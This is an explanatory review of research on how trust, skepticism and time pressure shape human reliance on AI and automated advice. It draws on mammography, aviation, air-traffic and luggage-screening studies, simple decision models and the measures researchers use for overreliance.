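# How Trust, Skepticism and Time Pressure Affect Human Reliance on AI Advice

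## What it means to accept, check or override AI advice

Human reliance on AI advice is the extent to which people's decisions follow recommendations from AI systems. Researchers have studied it for more than forty years, first with autopilots, alarms and industrial control systems, and more recently with chatbots and software that analyzes medical scans. In most of these settings, a person makes the final decision and can accept the recommendation, check it or override it. Their choice depends partly on how much they trust the system, whether they expect it to be wrong, and how much time they have.

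In breast cancer screening, a radiologist reads a long series of mammograms, most of them from healthy women, and decides for each one whether to call the woman back for tests. In one nationwide screening program, an AI tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with that tag, 30 seconds on those the AI left unclassified, and 99 seconds on those that involved its "safety net", an alert for suspicious findings.

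Suppose a radiologist opens a scan that the AI has tagged "normal" and marks it normal 16 seconds later. She may have searched the whole image and found nothing, or seen the tag and barely looked. Either way, the record shows a decision that matched the tag. Reading times can't show which she did, because scans that the AI tags as normal are presumably easier to read, and the program had no way to time the readings done without AI.

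*The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* tracked eleven radiologists as they read 18,680 chest X-rays, for two months with an AI's results visible and for two months without them. When the AI found nothing, the radiologists took an average of 10.8 seconds per image with its results and 13.1 seconds without. When it found something, seeing its results made no difference to their speed. A clean result from the AI therefore saved about two seconds per image, but reading times alone can't show whether the radiologists would have spent those seconds on useful searching.

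### Trust, reliance, verification and override

Trust is what a person feels or believes about the AI, while reliance is how far their final decision follows its advice. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual has something to lose. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. A radiologist might trust the AI a great deal and still read every image in full because her hospital insists on it, or she might trust it little and accept its tags because forty more scans are waiting. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automated system and intend to use it but don't have time to switch it on.

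People's stated attitudes toward automated advice can be a poor guide to how they act on it. In trials that the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues ran with pilots, a cockpit display falsely reported an engine fire during a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The pilots could have checked the message against five other indicators, which the researchers had reminded them of beforehand. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire.

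Verification means checking the advice against other evidence before deciding. For a radiologist, that evidence is the image. Override means deciding against the advice, rightly or wrongly. How often people override advice doesn't show how often they verify it, because a person may check the advice carefully and then accept it, or may reject every fourth recommendation as a rule without checking any of them.

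### Right and wrong ways to follow advice

Following advice that is wrong is overreliance. Rejecting advice that is right is underreliance. For a yes-or-no decision there are only four possible outcomes:

| | Person follows the advice | Person decides against it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct decision | Underreliance |
| Advice is wrong | Overreliance | Correct override |

In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), people reviewed emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The paper calls the two mistakes undercorrection, when a reviewer lets a wrong figure stand, and overcorrection, when a reviewer changes a right one.

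The table shows why a high acceptance rate alone doesn't tell us whether someone is using AI advice well. If an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, two readers can each accept its advice 90 times and get different results. One accepts the 90 right answers and overrides the 10 wrong ones, getting every case right. The other accepts 82 right answers and 8 wrong ones, and correctly overrides the other 2 wrong ones. That reader makes 84 correct decisions, fewer than the 90 they would have made by accepting everything without looking. A researcher can tell these readers apart only by knowing which advice was wrong, and in everyday use nobody may find that out for months, if ever.

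Calibrated trust matches how often the AI is right on the kind of case at hand. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds what the system can do and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. An AI could be right 95% of the time overall but far less often on some unusual type of scan. A radiologist who trusted it at 95% on every scan would then trust it too much on the unusual ones, which she needed to check herself. Lee and See use the term "specificity" for distinguishing between a system's functions in this way.

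Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice, or on the absence of an alert, instead of looking for evidence oneself. It leads people to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss something the aid didn't flag (an error of omission). A radiologist makes the first error when she recalls a healthy woman because the AI flagged a harmless spot, and the second when she misses a tumor because the AI raised no flag. Complacency, a related problem, is the failure to monitor a system closely enough, usually because it has worked well so far. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. The review treats complacency and automation bias together, although researchers had treated them separately for years.

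Even a clear case of overreliance need not be automation bias, because the person might have made the same mistake alone. Researchers can address this by getting the person's own answer first. A negative consultation occurs when someone changes a correct first answer to a wrong one after wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 microscope images, then repeat the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates on screen. They found a negative consultation rate of about 7%, and cite a range of 6% to 11% from earlier medical studies. This measure is stricter than the acceptance rate, but some of that 7% may be ordinary inconsistency, because experts also give different answers on different days without AI.

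### Where the idea came from

Concern about how well people supervise automated systems predates modern AI. In her short 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, observed that engineers automate factories and power plants because they consider human operators unreliable, then leave those same operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The remaining work is mostly monitoring, and even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Operators' skills also fade from lack of use, so they are out of practice when something goes wrong and they have to take over, which is when the job is hardest.

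Bainbridge's argument about checking is the one that matters most for AI advice. A computer can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, so no one can follow its decisions step by step as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the plant installed the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, the operator's judgment isn't a sound basis for checking it. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She also cites a 1980 experiment in which performance got worse with a computer's help, because the operators went on making the decisions themselves and now had to check the computer as well. She wrote that an operator who has to act quickly can do so only on minimum information.

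The argument applies only partly to scan reading. A radiologist has the same image as the AI and the training to read it, so verification is possible for her in a way that it wasn't for Bainbridge's operator, though she may not have time for it.

In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley gave the field much of its vocabulary. They defined misuse as overreliance on automation, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped, and is commonly caused by false alarms. These easily outnumber true alarms when faults are rare. If one case in 1,000 has a fault, and the alarm wrongly sounds in one of every 100 healthy cases, there will be about ten false alarms for every true one. People who learn to ignore such an alarm are judging it fairly accurately, but they will still miss the real fault. Parasuraman and Riley used a third term,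 abuse, for failures by designers and managers who automate a job without regard to how this affects the performance of the people still doing it.

Two years later, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured automation bias in an experiment that Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They kept a target centered with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge moved into its red zone. There were 100 such events. Half of the students had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six events, and on six other occasions it gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted.

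Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 3% of the same events. The comparison is persuasive because it shows that students could easily notice these events without the aid. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six. The 65% figure has no comparison group, since students without the aid never received those instructions, and Skitka treats it as descriptive.

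Over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better, averaging 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for those without it, because the aid prevented more errors than it caused. Its users guessed that it gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they followed most of its mistakes. Students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to make more errors of both kinds. The participants were undergraduates earning course credit, with nothing at stake, so the exact percentages shouldn't be applied to cockpits or hospitals. The trials with pilots suggest, though, that experience doesn't eliminate these errors.

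The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same tendency with current AI in medical diagnosis and other AI-assisted decisions, and growing evidence of it from work with generative AI. Its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Chatbots may strengthen it, because fluent and assured language can convey more confidence than an answer deserves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls that concern plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

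### What skepticism can mean

People use the word "skepticism" to mean at least three different things, so suggesting it as the solution to trusting an AI too much is ambiguous.

A radiologist can doubt a particular answer from an AI. If the AI has tagged a scan as normal but she thinks she sees a distortion in one corner, she knows where to look.

A person can also distrust AI in general, before seeing any of its answers. Beck and colleagues measured this attitude with six survey questions about AI and automation, which participants answered a week before they reviewed any AI suggestions. General distrust contains no information about which answers are wrong. If it makes people examine every case more closely, it will help them catch mistakes. If it only makes them more likely to reject advice, it will turn some overreliance into correct overrides, but also turn many correct decisions into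 underreliance. When the AI is usually right, the second effect can easily be larger.

Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgment over an algorithm's, even where the algorithm is more accurate. Experiments have found that people turn against an algorithm after watching it make a mistake, even when it outperforms humans overall. Five radiology societies, in their joint statement *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, describe algorithm aversion as the opposite of automation bias. That seems right as a description of two kinds of error, but it doesn't follow that people come in two types. Skitka's students, for example, underrated their aid but still obeyed it.

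### Kinds of time pressure

"Time pressure" is an equally loose term. Some experiments limit viewing time, so the image disappears after a short time and people can no longer check the advice against it. With an answer deadline, the evidence stays available but people must respond before time runs out. Skitka's simulator had a similar limit, since a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds in the red whether or not anyone had pressed the button. Under a deadline, people can still choose whether to look at the evidence first or go straight to the advice.

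Hospital radiologists mostly work through queues of scans. No single scan has a time limit, but each extra minute spent on one leaves less time for the rest, and the radiologist decides how to divide her time. She can spend 99 seconds on a worrying scan because she spent 16 on an easy one. *Radiologist burnout* describes how urgent cases, such as strokes and injuries, interrupt the order she had planned. It also notes that as the payment for each examination falls, radiologists have to read more of them to keep their income. Careful checking is allowed, but it therefore costs them money.

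Time pressure may push people toward the AI's advice, but it may also lead them to ignore it, because reading and considering advice takes time. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people depended on automation more under time constraints and another in which they depended on it less.

Relying more on AI under time pressure isn't always a mistake. If an image vanishes before anyone can take it in, and the AI is right nine times out of ten, following the AI is the best choice available, even though it will sometimes lead to a wrong answer. A radiologist who has the image in front of her and a minute to spare has better options than simply following the AI.

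## Why trust and time should matter, and how reliance is measured

A radiologist with a minute to spare can look at a scan again before she accepts the AI's tag. Whether she should depends on how likely the tag is to be wrong, how good she is at spotting an error, how much harm the error would do, and how much time and effort the second look would take. A small model combines these four factors, using invented numbers for illustration only.

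### When a check is worth making

Let p be the chance, in the person's own estimation, that the advice is right. Let d be the chance that a check catches an error if there is one, L the loss she avoids by catching it, and c the cost of the check, in the same units as L. A check only helps when the advice is wrong and she notices, so it pays when

(1 − p) × d × L > c

Suppose a radiologist believes that the AI is right 95% of the time, catches 80% of its errors when she checks, and puts the loss from an uncaught error at 100. A check prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4. If she values the time it takes at 2, she checks. If a deadline raises that value to 5, because each minute of checking now takes time from another patient's scan, she stops checking even though she trusts the AI as much as before.

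A skeptical colleague thinks the AI is right only 80% of the time. She expects a check to gain 16, more than the 5 she gives up to do it, so she keeps checking. But deadlines also make checks less thorough. If she has time only for a glance that catches 20% of errors, her expected gain also falls to 4, and she stops checking too.

Skepticism therefore doesn't always change what people do. If someone's p drops from 95% to 90%, her gain from checking doubles from 4 to 8. This changes her decision only if the burden of checking is between 4 and 8, because at 2 she was already checking and at 10 she still won't. If an experiment finds no difference between trusting and skeptical users, checking may have been too easy or too burdensome for skepticism to matter.

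The model leaves out the possibility that a check goes wrong. Suppose that a second look has a 5% chance of leading the radiologist to abandon a correct answer, at the same loss of 100. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, her expected loss from these mistakes is 0.95 × 0.05 × 100 = 4.75 per check, more than the 4 she gains. She would do better not to check, even if checking took no time or effort. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) cites findings that people often make an automated system perform worse when they intervene to improve it. It also points out that we can't tell whether people rely on a system too much without first working out how much checking would be best.

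Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) develop a fuller version of the simple model in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. Their "verification surplus" is the chance of an AI error, times the chance of detecting it, times the value of correcting it, minus the effort of checking. The value of correcting is lower than the simple model's L, because a worker who spots an error has to redo the task, which takes effort and may produce another wrong answer. Workers can also choose how much effort to put into checking, with each extra bit catching fewer errors than the last. Even so, behavior in the model changes abruptly with skill at spotting errors, so one worker may delegate the task and check the result while another with almost the same skill delegates without checking.

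Huang and colleagues' result follows from workers weighing the cost of checking against its benefit to themselves, and doesn't require bias or misplaced trust. Their choices can hurt the employer if it loses more from errors than they do. If a missed tumor is a loss of 100 to the hospital but only 30 to the radiologist, she gains 1.2 from a check and will skip one that costs 2, even though the hospital would want her to make it.

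*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people rely less on wrong AI advice when it is easier to check. In five studies, 731 people had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested an exit that was right 80% of the time. When the AI gave no explanation, people accepted more wrong exits in medium-sized mazes than in small ones, where checking was easy. Highlighting the AI's proposed path, which ran through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong, reduced overreliance in the largest mazes. Written directions ("left, up, right") took more effort to follow and were less effective than highlighting in both medium and large mazes. The 15 people who saw a version in which the path turned blue after crossing a wall, making errors obvious, accepted no wrong suggestions.

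The results also supported the model's prediction about benefits. People overrelied less when a correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent. Solving mazes is very different from making medical decisions, and because the results are averages over many people, they don't show that anyone consciously made the trade-off the model describes. They do show that how much people overrely depends partly on the circumstances.

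### When checking isn't possible

Sometimes a person can't check the AI's advice and can only choose between its answer and her own. Suppose there are two possible answers, and she and the AI make mistakes independently. When they disagree, exactly one is right. If she has nothing else to go on and both kinds of error are equally bad, she should choose her own answer if she is right more often than the AI, and the AI's answer if it is right more often.

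Suppose a person is right 85% of the time and the AI 80%. In 100 cases, they will disagree on about 29. She is right in 17 of those and the AI in 12, so she should keep her own answers. If time pressure lowers her accuracy to 65% while the AI's stays at 80%, they will disagree on 41 cases. The AI is right in 28 of those, so she should follow its advice.

As a result, her overreliance rises sharply. When she kept her own answers, she shared the AI's wrong answer in only 3 cases out of 100. When she follows it every time, she accepts all 20 of its wrong answers, but she also gets 80 cases right instead of the 65 she would get on her own. More reliance under pressure can therefore be reasonable, even when it means accepting more wrong advice. A person who can't tell good advice from bad can't accept more of the good without also accepting more of the bad.

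Effort tilts the choice further toward the AI. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, compare accepting the advice with solving the problem oneself, and find that a rational person accepts when

P(AI) ≥ P(human) − effort ÷ (reward + penalty)

Here P is the chance of being right, the reward is for a correct answer and the penalty is for a wrong one. If a correct answer earns 6, a wrong one loses 4 and solving the problem takes effort worth 1, the last term is 0.1. A person who is right 85% of the time will then accept advice from an AI that is right only 75% of the time. If the effort rises to 2, as it might under a tight schedule, the same person will accept advice from an AI that is right only 65% of the time. In an experiment with 180 people, Holstein and colleagues reduced overreliance by paying a bonus for correct independent answers on images where the AI's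 confidence was low. A smaller bonus on every image led people to sacrifice accuracy to earn it.

All this assumes that people know how accurate they are. In 1992 Lee and Moray proposed that operators choose between automatic and manual control by weighing their trust in the automatic controller against their confidence in running the system by hand. Either can be mistaken. A rushed radiologist whose accuracy has fallen to 65% but who still believes it is 85% will override an AI that is 80% accurate when she should follow it. One who panics and underrates herself will follow the AI when she should trust her own judgment. Time pressure can therefore increase reliance by lowering self-confidence, even if trust in the AI stays the same. Rosbach and colleagues found a pattern of this kind among pathology experts, who relied slightly less on the AI for images where they had felt more confident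 without it.

### Choosing not to look, and failing to see

In the models so far, people choose how much attention to give, which economists call rational inattention. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) applies this idea to advice that arrives before a person has made the effort to gather any information of her own. She may then gather less, and her final decision can be worse than it would have been without the AI, even though she has made the best choice for herself once the saved effort is counted.

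Other researchers think that much inattention isn't a choice. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* gives attention the central role in both complacency and automation bias. It concludes that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency and that training or instructions can't prevent automation bias. Experts show both, and automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. In the checking model, a distracted person may look at the scan but take in very little, so d falls even though she believes she has checked.

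The two accounts suggest different remedies. Someone who chooses to skip checks should resume them when the stakes rise, as people did in the mazes. Someone who looks at the output but misses the errors may need fewer competing tasks, which a bigger bonus won't provide. Both seem to happen. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people described adjusting how closely they supervised an AI to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. These factors closely match the model's terms. People also described lapses they hadn't noticed at the time. One recalled that a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it".

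### How advice enters a quick decision

Many laboratory decisions take only a second or two, which leaves little time to weigh downsides. Psychologists describe such decisions with evidence-accumulation models, the best known of which is the drift-diffusion model. In this model, a person takes in noisy evidence bit by bit and keeps a running total. The total starts somewhere between two boundaries, one for each answer, and the person gives the answer whose boundary it reaches first. The drift rate is the average speed at which the total moves toward the correct boundary, and it is higher when the evidence is clear. Decisions are slow and careful when the boundaries are far apart. People in a hurry can move them closer together, which leads to more mistakes.

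Advice can affect a decision in two ways. It can shift the starting point toward the recommended answer before the person has looked at anything, or it can act as evidence and change the drift rate. The difference matters a lot under time pressure. In another invented example, the total drift toward the correct answer is one unit per second, the random variation over each second has a standard deviation of one unit, and the boundaries are 1.5 units either side of the middle. A person who starts in the middle is right 95% of the time. If wrong advice shifts her starting point 0.3 units toward the wrong answer, that falls to 91%.

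Halving the distance to the boundaries mimics haste. She is then right 82% of the time without advice, but only 62% with the same shift toward the wrong answer. Wrong advice now lowers her accuracy by about 19 percentage points, up from 4, because she gathers too little evidence to make up for the bad start. Right advice also helps her more than before, raising her accuracy from 82% to 92%. If the wrong advice had instead reduced her drift rate by a fifth, it would have lowered her accuracy by about 4 points without haste and 5 with it.

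van Rossum (2025), in *Under Pressure*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University, fitted this model to an experiment. Seventy-four participants judged patterns resembling QR codes, some with advice from a human and some with advice from an AI. The advice was right 60% or 80% of the time, and participants had either enough time or too little. Advice worked mainly by shifting the starting point, and the shift toward agreement was larger with the better advice and under time pressure.

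With enough time, participants whose AI adviser was right 60% of the time started out leaning against its advice. That was a mistake, because in a two-option task 60% is still better than chance. Time pressure reduced this aversion but left reliance on the AI's 80% advice about the same. With a human adviser, time pressure increased agreement, but only when the advice was good. These results come from one thesis with one artificial task, but they show that the effect of time pressure on reliance can depend on who gives the advice and how accurate it is.

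Air-traffic researchers have reached a different view of the stage at which advice affects a decision. In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues had 24 people each make 2,400 decisions about whether two aircraft would pass too close to each other. An aid that was right 90% of the time advised them on half of these decisions. People were correct 94% of the time when the aid was right, 73% when it was wrong, and 89% without it. Weighted by how often the aid was right, their overall accuracy with advice was about 92%, slightly better than either the people or the aid alone.

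Strickland and colleagues used a related model in which evidence for each of two answers builds up separately until one reaches a threshold. The advice mostly slowed the build-up of evidence for the answer it opposed. It did little to speed up the answer it favored, so people still needed evidence from the screen before they could respond. The response times fit this pattern. Right advice didn't make correct answers faster, but when the advice was wrong, correct answers took 2.48 seconds instead of 2.02. The researchers found no support for an initial jump in evidence, which would act much like a shifted starting point. They conclude that an imperfect aid may be a poor choice where time is very short.

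Their payment scheme may explain part of the difference from Utrecht. Wrongly accepting the aid's advice cost nine times as much as wrongly rejecting it, so people had good reason to look at the screen. The aid's reliability also matters. *Automated decision aids* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2022), a later air-traffic experiment, compared aids that were right 75% and 95% of the time. People used the 75% aid mostly as an adviser. With the 95% aid, the advice counted as direct evidence for an answer, so it was more able to trigger a response on its own. People who used the advice in this way also tended to report more trust. Loft and his co-authors see this as a possible way that trust affects decisions. The earlier experiment found no significant link between trust ratings and the aid's effects, but its 24 participants were too few to rule one out.

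Skepticism can also appear as caution. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025), people looked for bone fractures in X-rays, with advice that supposedly came from an algorithm or a human. They took longer over the algorithm's advice because they demanded more evidence before answering. Their starting preference and speed of gathering evidence were the same for both advisers. This kind of skepticism looks like checking, and a deadline would reduce it first.

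Researchers infer the starting point and threshold from the pattern of answers and response times, rather than observing them directly. Boag (2025) explains in *An Expert Guide to Planning Experimental Tasks For Evidence Accumulation Modeling* that this inference is valid only if the task closely matches the model's assumptions.

### What the common measures miss

Most experiments use simpler measures. A common measure of overreliance is the share of wrong advice that people accept. In a task with two options, such as deciding whether two photographs show the same face, a person who ignores the advice and guesses will appear to accept half of the wrong advice by chance. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave their mazes four exits partly to lower this figure to 25%. If time pressure makes people guess more, measured overreliance can rise even if nobody is following the AI's advice.

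**Weight of advice** is for numerical estimates. It is the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final − first) ÷ (advice − first)

Weight of advice measures how far people move from their first estimate toward the advice they receive, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they adopt it. A pathologist who first estimates 20% tumor cells, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has a weight of advice of 0.5. According to Rosbach and colleagues, people typically move only about 30% of the way toward outside advice, although moving halfway would generally be sensible if the advice is well meant and independent of their own estimate. General practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI's help averaged about 0.54.

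The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the formula divides by zero, and it can give extreme values when the two are close. Going from 39% to 42% after advice of 40% gives a weight of 3. Researchers often cut such values to fit between 0 and 1, which distorts the average. Rosbach and colleagues used a version that always stays in that range but doesn't show the direction of the change. If the pathologist reacts to the AI's 40% by lowering her estimate from 20% to 10%, the usual formula gives −0.5 and theirs gives 0.25, as if she had moved a little toward the AI. Neither version measures whether the advice was good.

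**Switch rate given disagreement** is the equivalent measure for choices between fixed answers. If a person's first answer differs from the AI's in 20 of 100 cases and she changes to the AI's answer in 8 of them, her switch rate is 40%. This is more informative than her overall agreement of 88%, because she already agreed with the AI in 80 cases before seeing its advice. But the switch rate doesn't distinguish good switches from bad ones. It also requires a first answer, and asking for one changes the situation, because a person who has committed to an answer has already done much of the work of checking the advice, unlike the radiologist who sees the AI's tag before she looks at the scan.

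**Negative consultations** are switches from a right answer to a wrong one. In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, an estimate was right if it fell on the correct side of 25% tumor cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. The experts changed sides to agree with the AI in 67 of 560 cases, of which 29 were improvements and 38 were negative consultations. By this count the AI did slightly more harm than good, yet the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average with its help. Without a time limit, their average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. The two measures can disagree because a move from 24% to 26% can be a negative consultation, while an improvement from 80% to 60% isn't counted because it doesn't cross the 25% line.

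The rate is also hard to compare between studies. Rosbach and colleagues divide by all 560 cases, including those where the AI was right and a negative consultation was impossible, so an AI that is wrong in 5% of cases can't produce a rate above 5%, even if users follow all of its advice. And the measure misses cases where a person's first answer was wrong and the AI's matching error stopped them from reconsidering.

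**Signal-detection sensitivity** separates the ability to spot wrong advice from a general readiness to reject advice. Wrong advice is the signal, and an override is the response. For example, one person might override 80% of wrong advice and 10% of right advice, while another overrides 94% of wrong advice and 29% of right advice. They are about equally good at telling right advice from wrong, because when each percentage is converted to a position on the normal curve, each person's two positions are about 2.1 standard deviations apart. The second person is just more willing to reject advice. In 1,000 cases with an AI that is right 95% of the time, the second person catches 7 more errors than the first but also rejects about 180 more correct answers.

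Sensitivity is therefore the best of these measures for finding out what skepticism does. It should rise if skeptics check advice more effectively and stay the same if they merely reject more of it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a similar distinction in work by Schemmer and colleagues, between being able to tell good advice from bad and acting on that ability. However, to measure sensitivity, researchers need to know the right answers and give each person plenty of wrong advice. If an AI errs once in 20 cases, a session of 40 cases offers only two chances to catch an error.

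**Time spent checking** can't show by itself how much someone checked, even though it seems the most direct measure. The mammogram reading times had the same limitation. In the X-ray experiments people took longer because they were being cautious, and in the air-traffic experiment because the advice conflicted with what they saw. People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* associated their own lapses with changes in how they prompted, read, verified and divided their attention, and no single behavior reliably marked good or bad oversight. Time is most useful alongside a measure of whether people caught the errors.

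### Do long experiments create overreliance?

To collect enough data, researchers usually give each participant a long run of similar tasks, often between 20 and 50. The repetition itself could make people careless. Zhang, Tong and colleagues tested this in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* They had 47 people read 50 short biographies and choose each person's occupation from five options. An AI suggested an answer each time, and one suggestion in every block of five was wrong. Some participants did all 50 in one session, while others did ten sessions of five, at least an hour apart.

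In the single session, overreliance rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block, or about 13 points from first to last. The time per biography fell from about 24 seconds to about 10. Practice could explain the faster pace, but it should also have made people better at catching errors, and they got worse.

Splitting the work into short sessions didn't help. Participants in the short sessions also agreed with the AI more and took less time as they went on, and in one analysis they overrelied more than those who did everything at once. Overreliance did fall slightly among those with short sessions and no AI explanations, but with only 47 people across four groups, Zhang and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this. Many participants found ten sessions annoying, so the breaks may not have been refreshing.

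Besides tiredness, another possible cause is growing trust. People may trust an AI more as they see it give plausible answers, which would give them less reason to check in any setting. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) includes this effect in its model, where each outcome changes a person's belief about the AI, which affects whether she checks next time. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because a tired person and a newly trusting one would both speed up and accept more errors.

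The objection is stronger for some uses of AI than for others. An experiment may exaggerate how readily someone who asks a chatbot a single question about a contract would accept a wrong answer, because her situation is very different from that of a participant on her fiftieth biography. A radiologist halfway through a morning's mammograms is in much the same situation as the participant, though she has more cases to get through.

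## Laboratory experiments that shorten viewing time

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), Rice, Keller and colleagues had people look for targets in a simulated drone task with a diagnostic aid. They varied the aid's reliability and the time people had. People in a hurry depended on the aid more than people who had longer to evaluate its recommendations. This improved their performance when the aid was highly reliable, but time pressure made performance worse when the aid was unreliable.

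Deferring to an aid generally helps people when the aid is more accurate than they are and hurts them when it is less accurate. People with less time to look also make more mistakes of their own, which probably added to the harm from the unreliable aid.

Rice and colleagues suggest that time pressure could get people to use reliable aids they would otherwise neglect. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) describes the experiment by Rice and Keller that made this idea attractive. People with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid, and did worse with it than the aid would have done alone. People under time pressure tended to comply with the aid, and did as well as it or better. Matching the aid is a weak argument for hurrying people, since an employer could get the same result by letting the aid decide, but beating it is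 more interesting because it requires people to correct more of the aid's mistakes than they add.

Tunstall and Rice then varied how hard the targets were to find. Time pressure helped less when the targets were easy, probably because a person can spot an easy target even in a brief look and has less to gain from the aid.

People who get used to complying with an aid under time pressure can keep complying after the pressure ends. In *Retention of a Time Pressure Heuristic in a Target Identification Task*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2010) gave 72 students two sessions with an aid that was right 95% of the time. Some students worked under time pressure in both sessions, some in neither, and some in only the first or only the second. Those who started under pressure did just as well in the second session whether or not the pressure continued. They had learned that complying worked, and they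 kept doing it when they had time to overrule the aid.

The habit does little harm with an aid that good, but it would do more if the aid got worse between sessions and people didn't notice. A radiologist who learned to accept an AI's tags during a busy winter might still accept them in spring, when she has time to look properly.

### Advice before or after looking

Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin found less benefit in shortening viewing time. In one study, people had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage, some with an aid and some without. Those with an aid agreed with many of its wrong recommendations, according to Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*.

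In the first of the study's two experiments, the aid gave its advice before people inspected the image, and time pressure hurt their performance with or without an aid. In the second, people inspected the image, then saw the advice, then decided, and time pressure hurt only those who worked without an aid. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, even with a highly reliable aid, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

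People who see the advice second have already looked at the images themselves, so they can tell from a disagreement which ones to doubt. But the comparison is between two separate experiments, so something other than when the advice appeared may explain part of the difference. Advice that comes first also has a practical advantage. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that people under time pressure answered significantly faster when the advice came first than when it came second.

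In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, the Berlin researchers Rieger and Manzey also measured how much of an image people looked at. Participants searched for target letters in simulated medical images, which they inspected with a mouse so that the researchers could track the search. Time pressure made people who worked alone worse at telling whether an image contained a target, but it did not have this effect on people with a highly reliable aid.

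People searched less of the image when they were short of time, and also when they had the aid. Rieger and Manzey take this as a sign that people followed the aid without checking it thoroughly. This measure is better evidence about verification than the radiologists' reading times because it records how much of the image people examined.

Yet people with the aid did worse than the aid alone, however much time they had. They would have matched it by simply following it, so they must have overridden some of its correct advice, even though they searched less of the image than people working alone.

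### An aid not worth deferring to

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, tested a weaker aid, which was right 85% of the time. Forty-five novices looked for guns and knives in X-rays of bags. One group had 5 seconds per bag and the other had 10. After a brief glimpse of the whole bag, participants could see only the part under a small window that they moved over the image. For half of the bags, a green or red circle first showed whether the aid had found a threat.

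Time pressure lowered accuracy from 90.4% to 83.7%, but hurried people showed no sign of relying more on the aid. The aid also lowered accuracy slightly, from 88.3% without it to 86.3% with it.

Rieger and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of the drone experiments partly because the drone experiments put people under much stronger time pressure, which may have forced them to depend on the aid. They add that the luggage task was fairly easy and the aid only moderately reliable, so it made sense not to depend on it too much. Even the hurried group, at 83.7%, was almost as accurate as the aid.

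That comparison somewhat understates the aid's ability, because the researchers had set it up to raise too many alarms. The aid scored 2.59 on signal-detection sensitivity, which sets aside how readily someone raises the alarm, compared with 1.96 for the hurried group and 2.81 for the unhurried group. Hurried people therefore had something to gain from the aid that unhurried people didn't, but they showed no clear sign of using it more. With only about 22 people in each group, however, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

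The aid's green circles were more reliable than its red ones. In each block of 60 bags, it raised eight false alarms and missed one weapon, so a green circle was right 22 times out of 23 and a red one 29 times out of 37. People did rely on the aid in one respect, since they stopped searching harmless bags sooner when they had it. Most of those bags got a green circle, which is similar to the "normal" tag on a mammogram.

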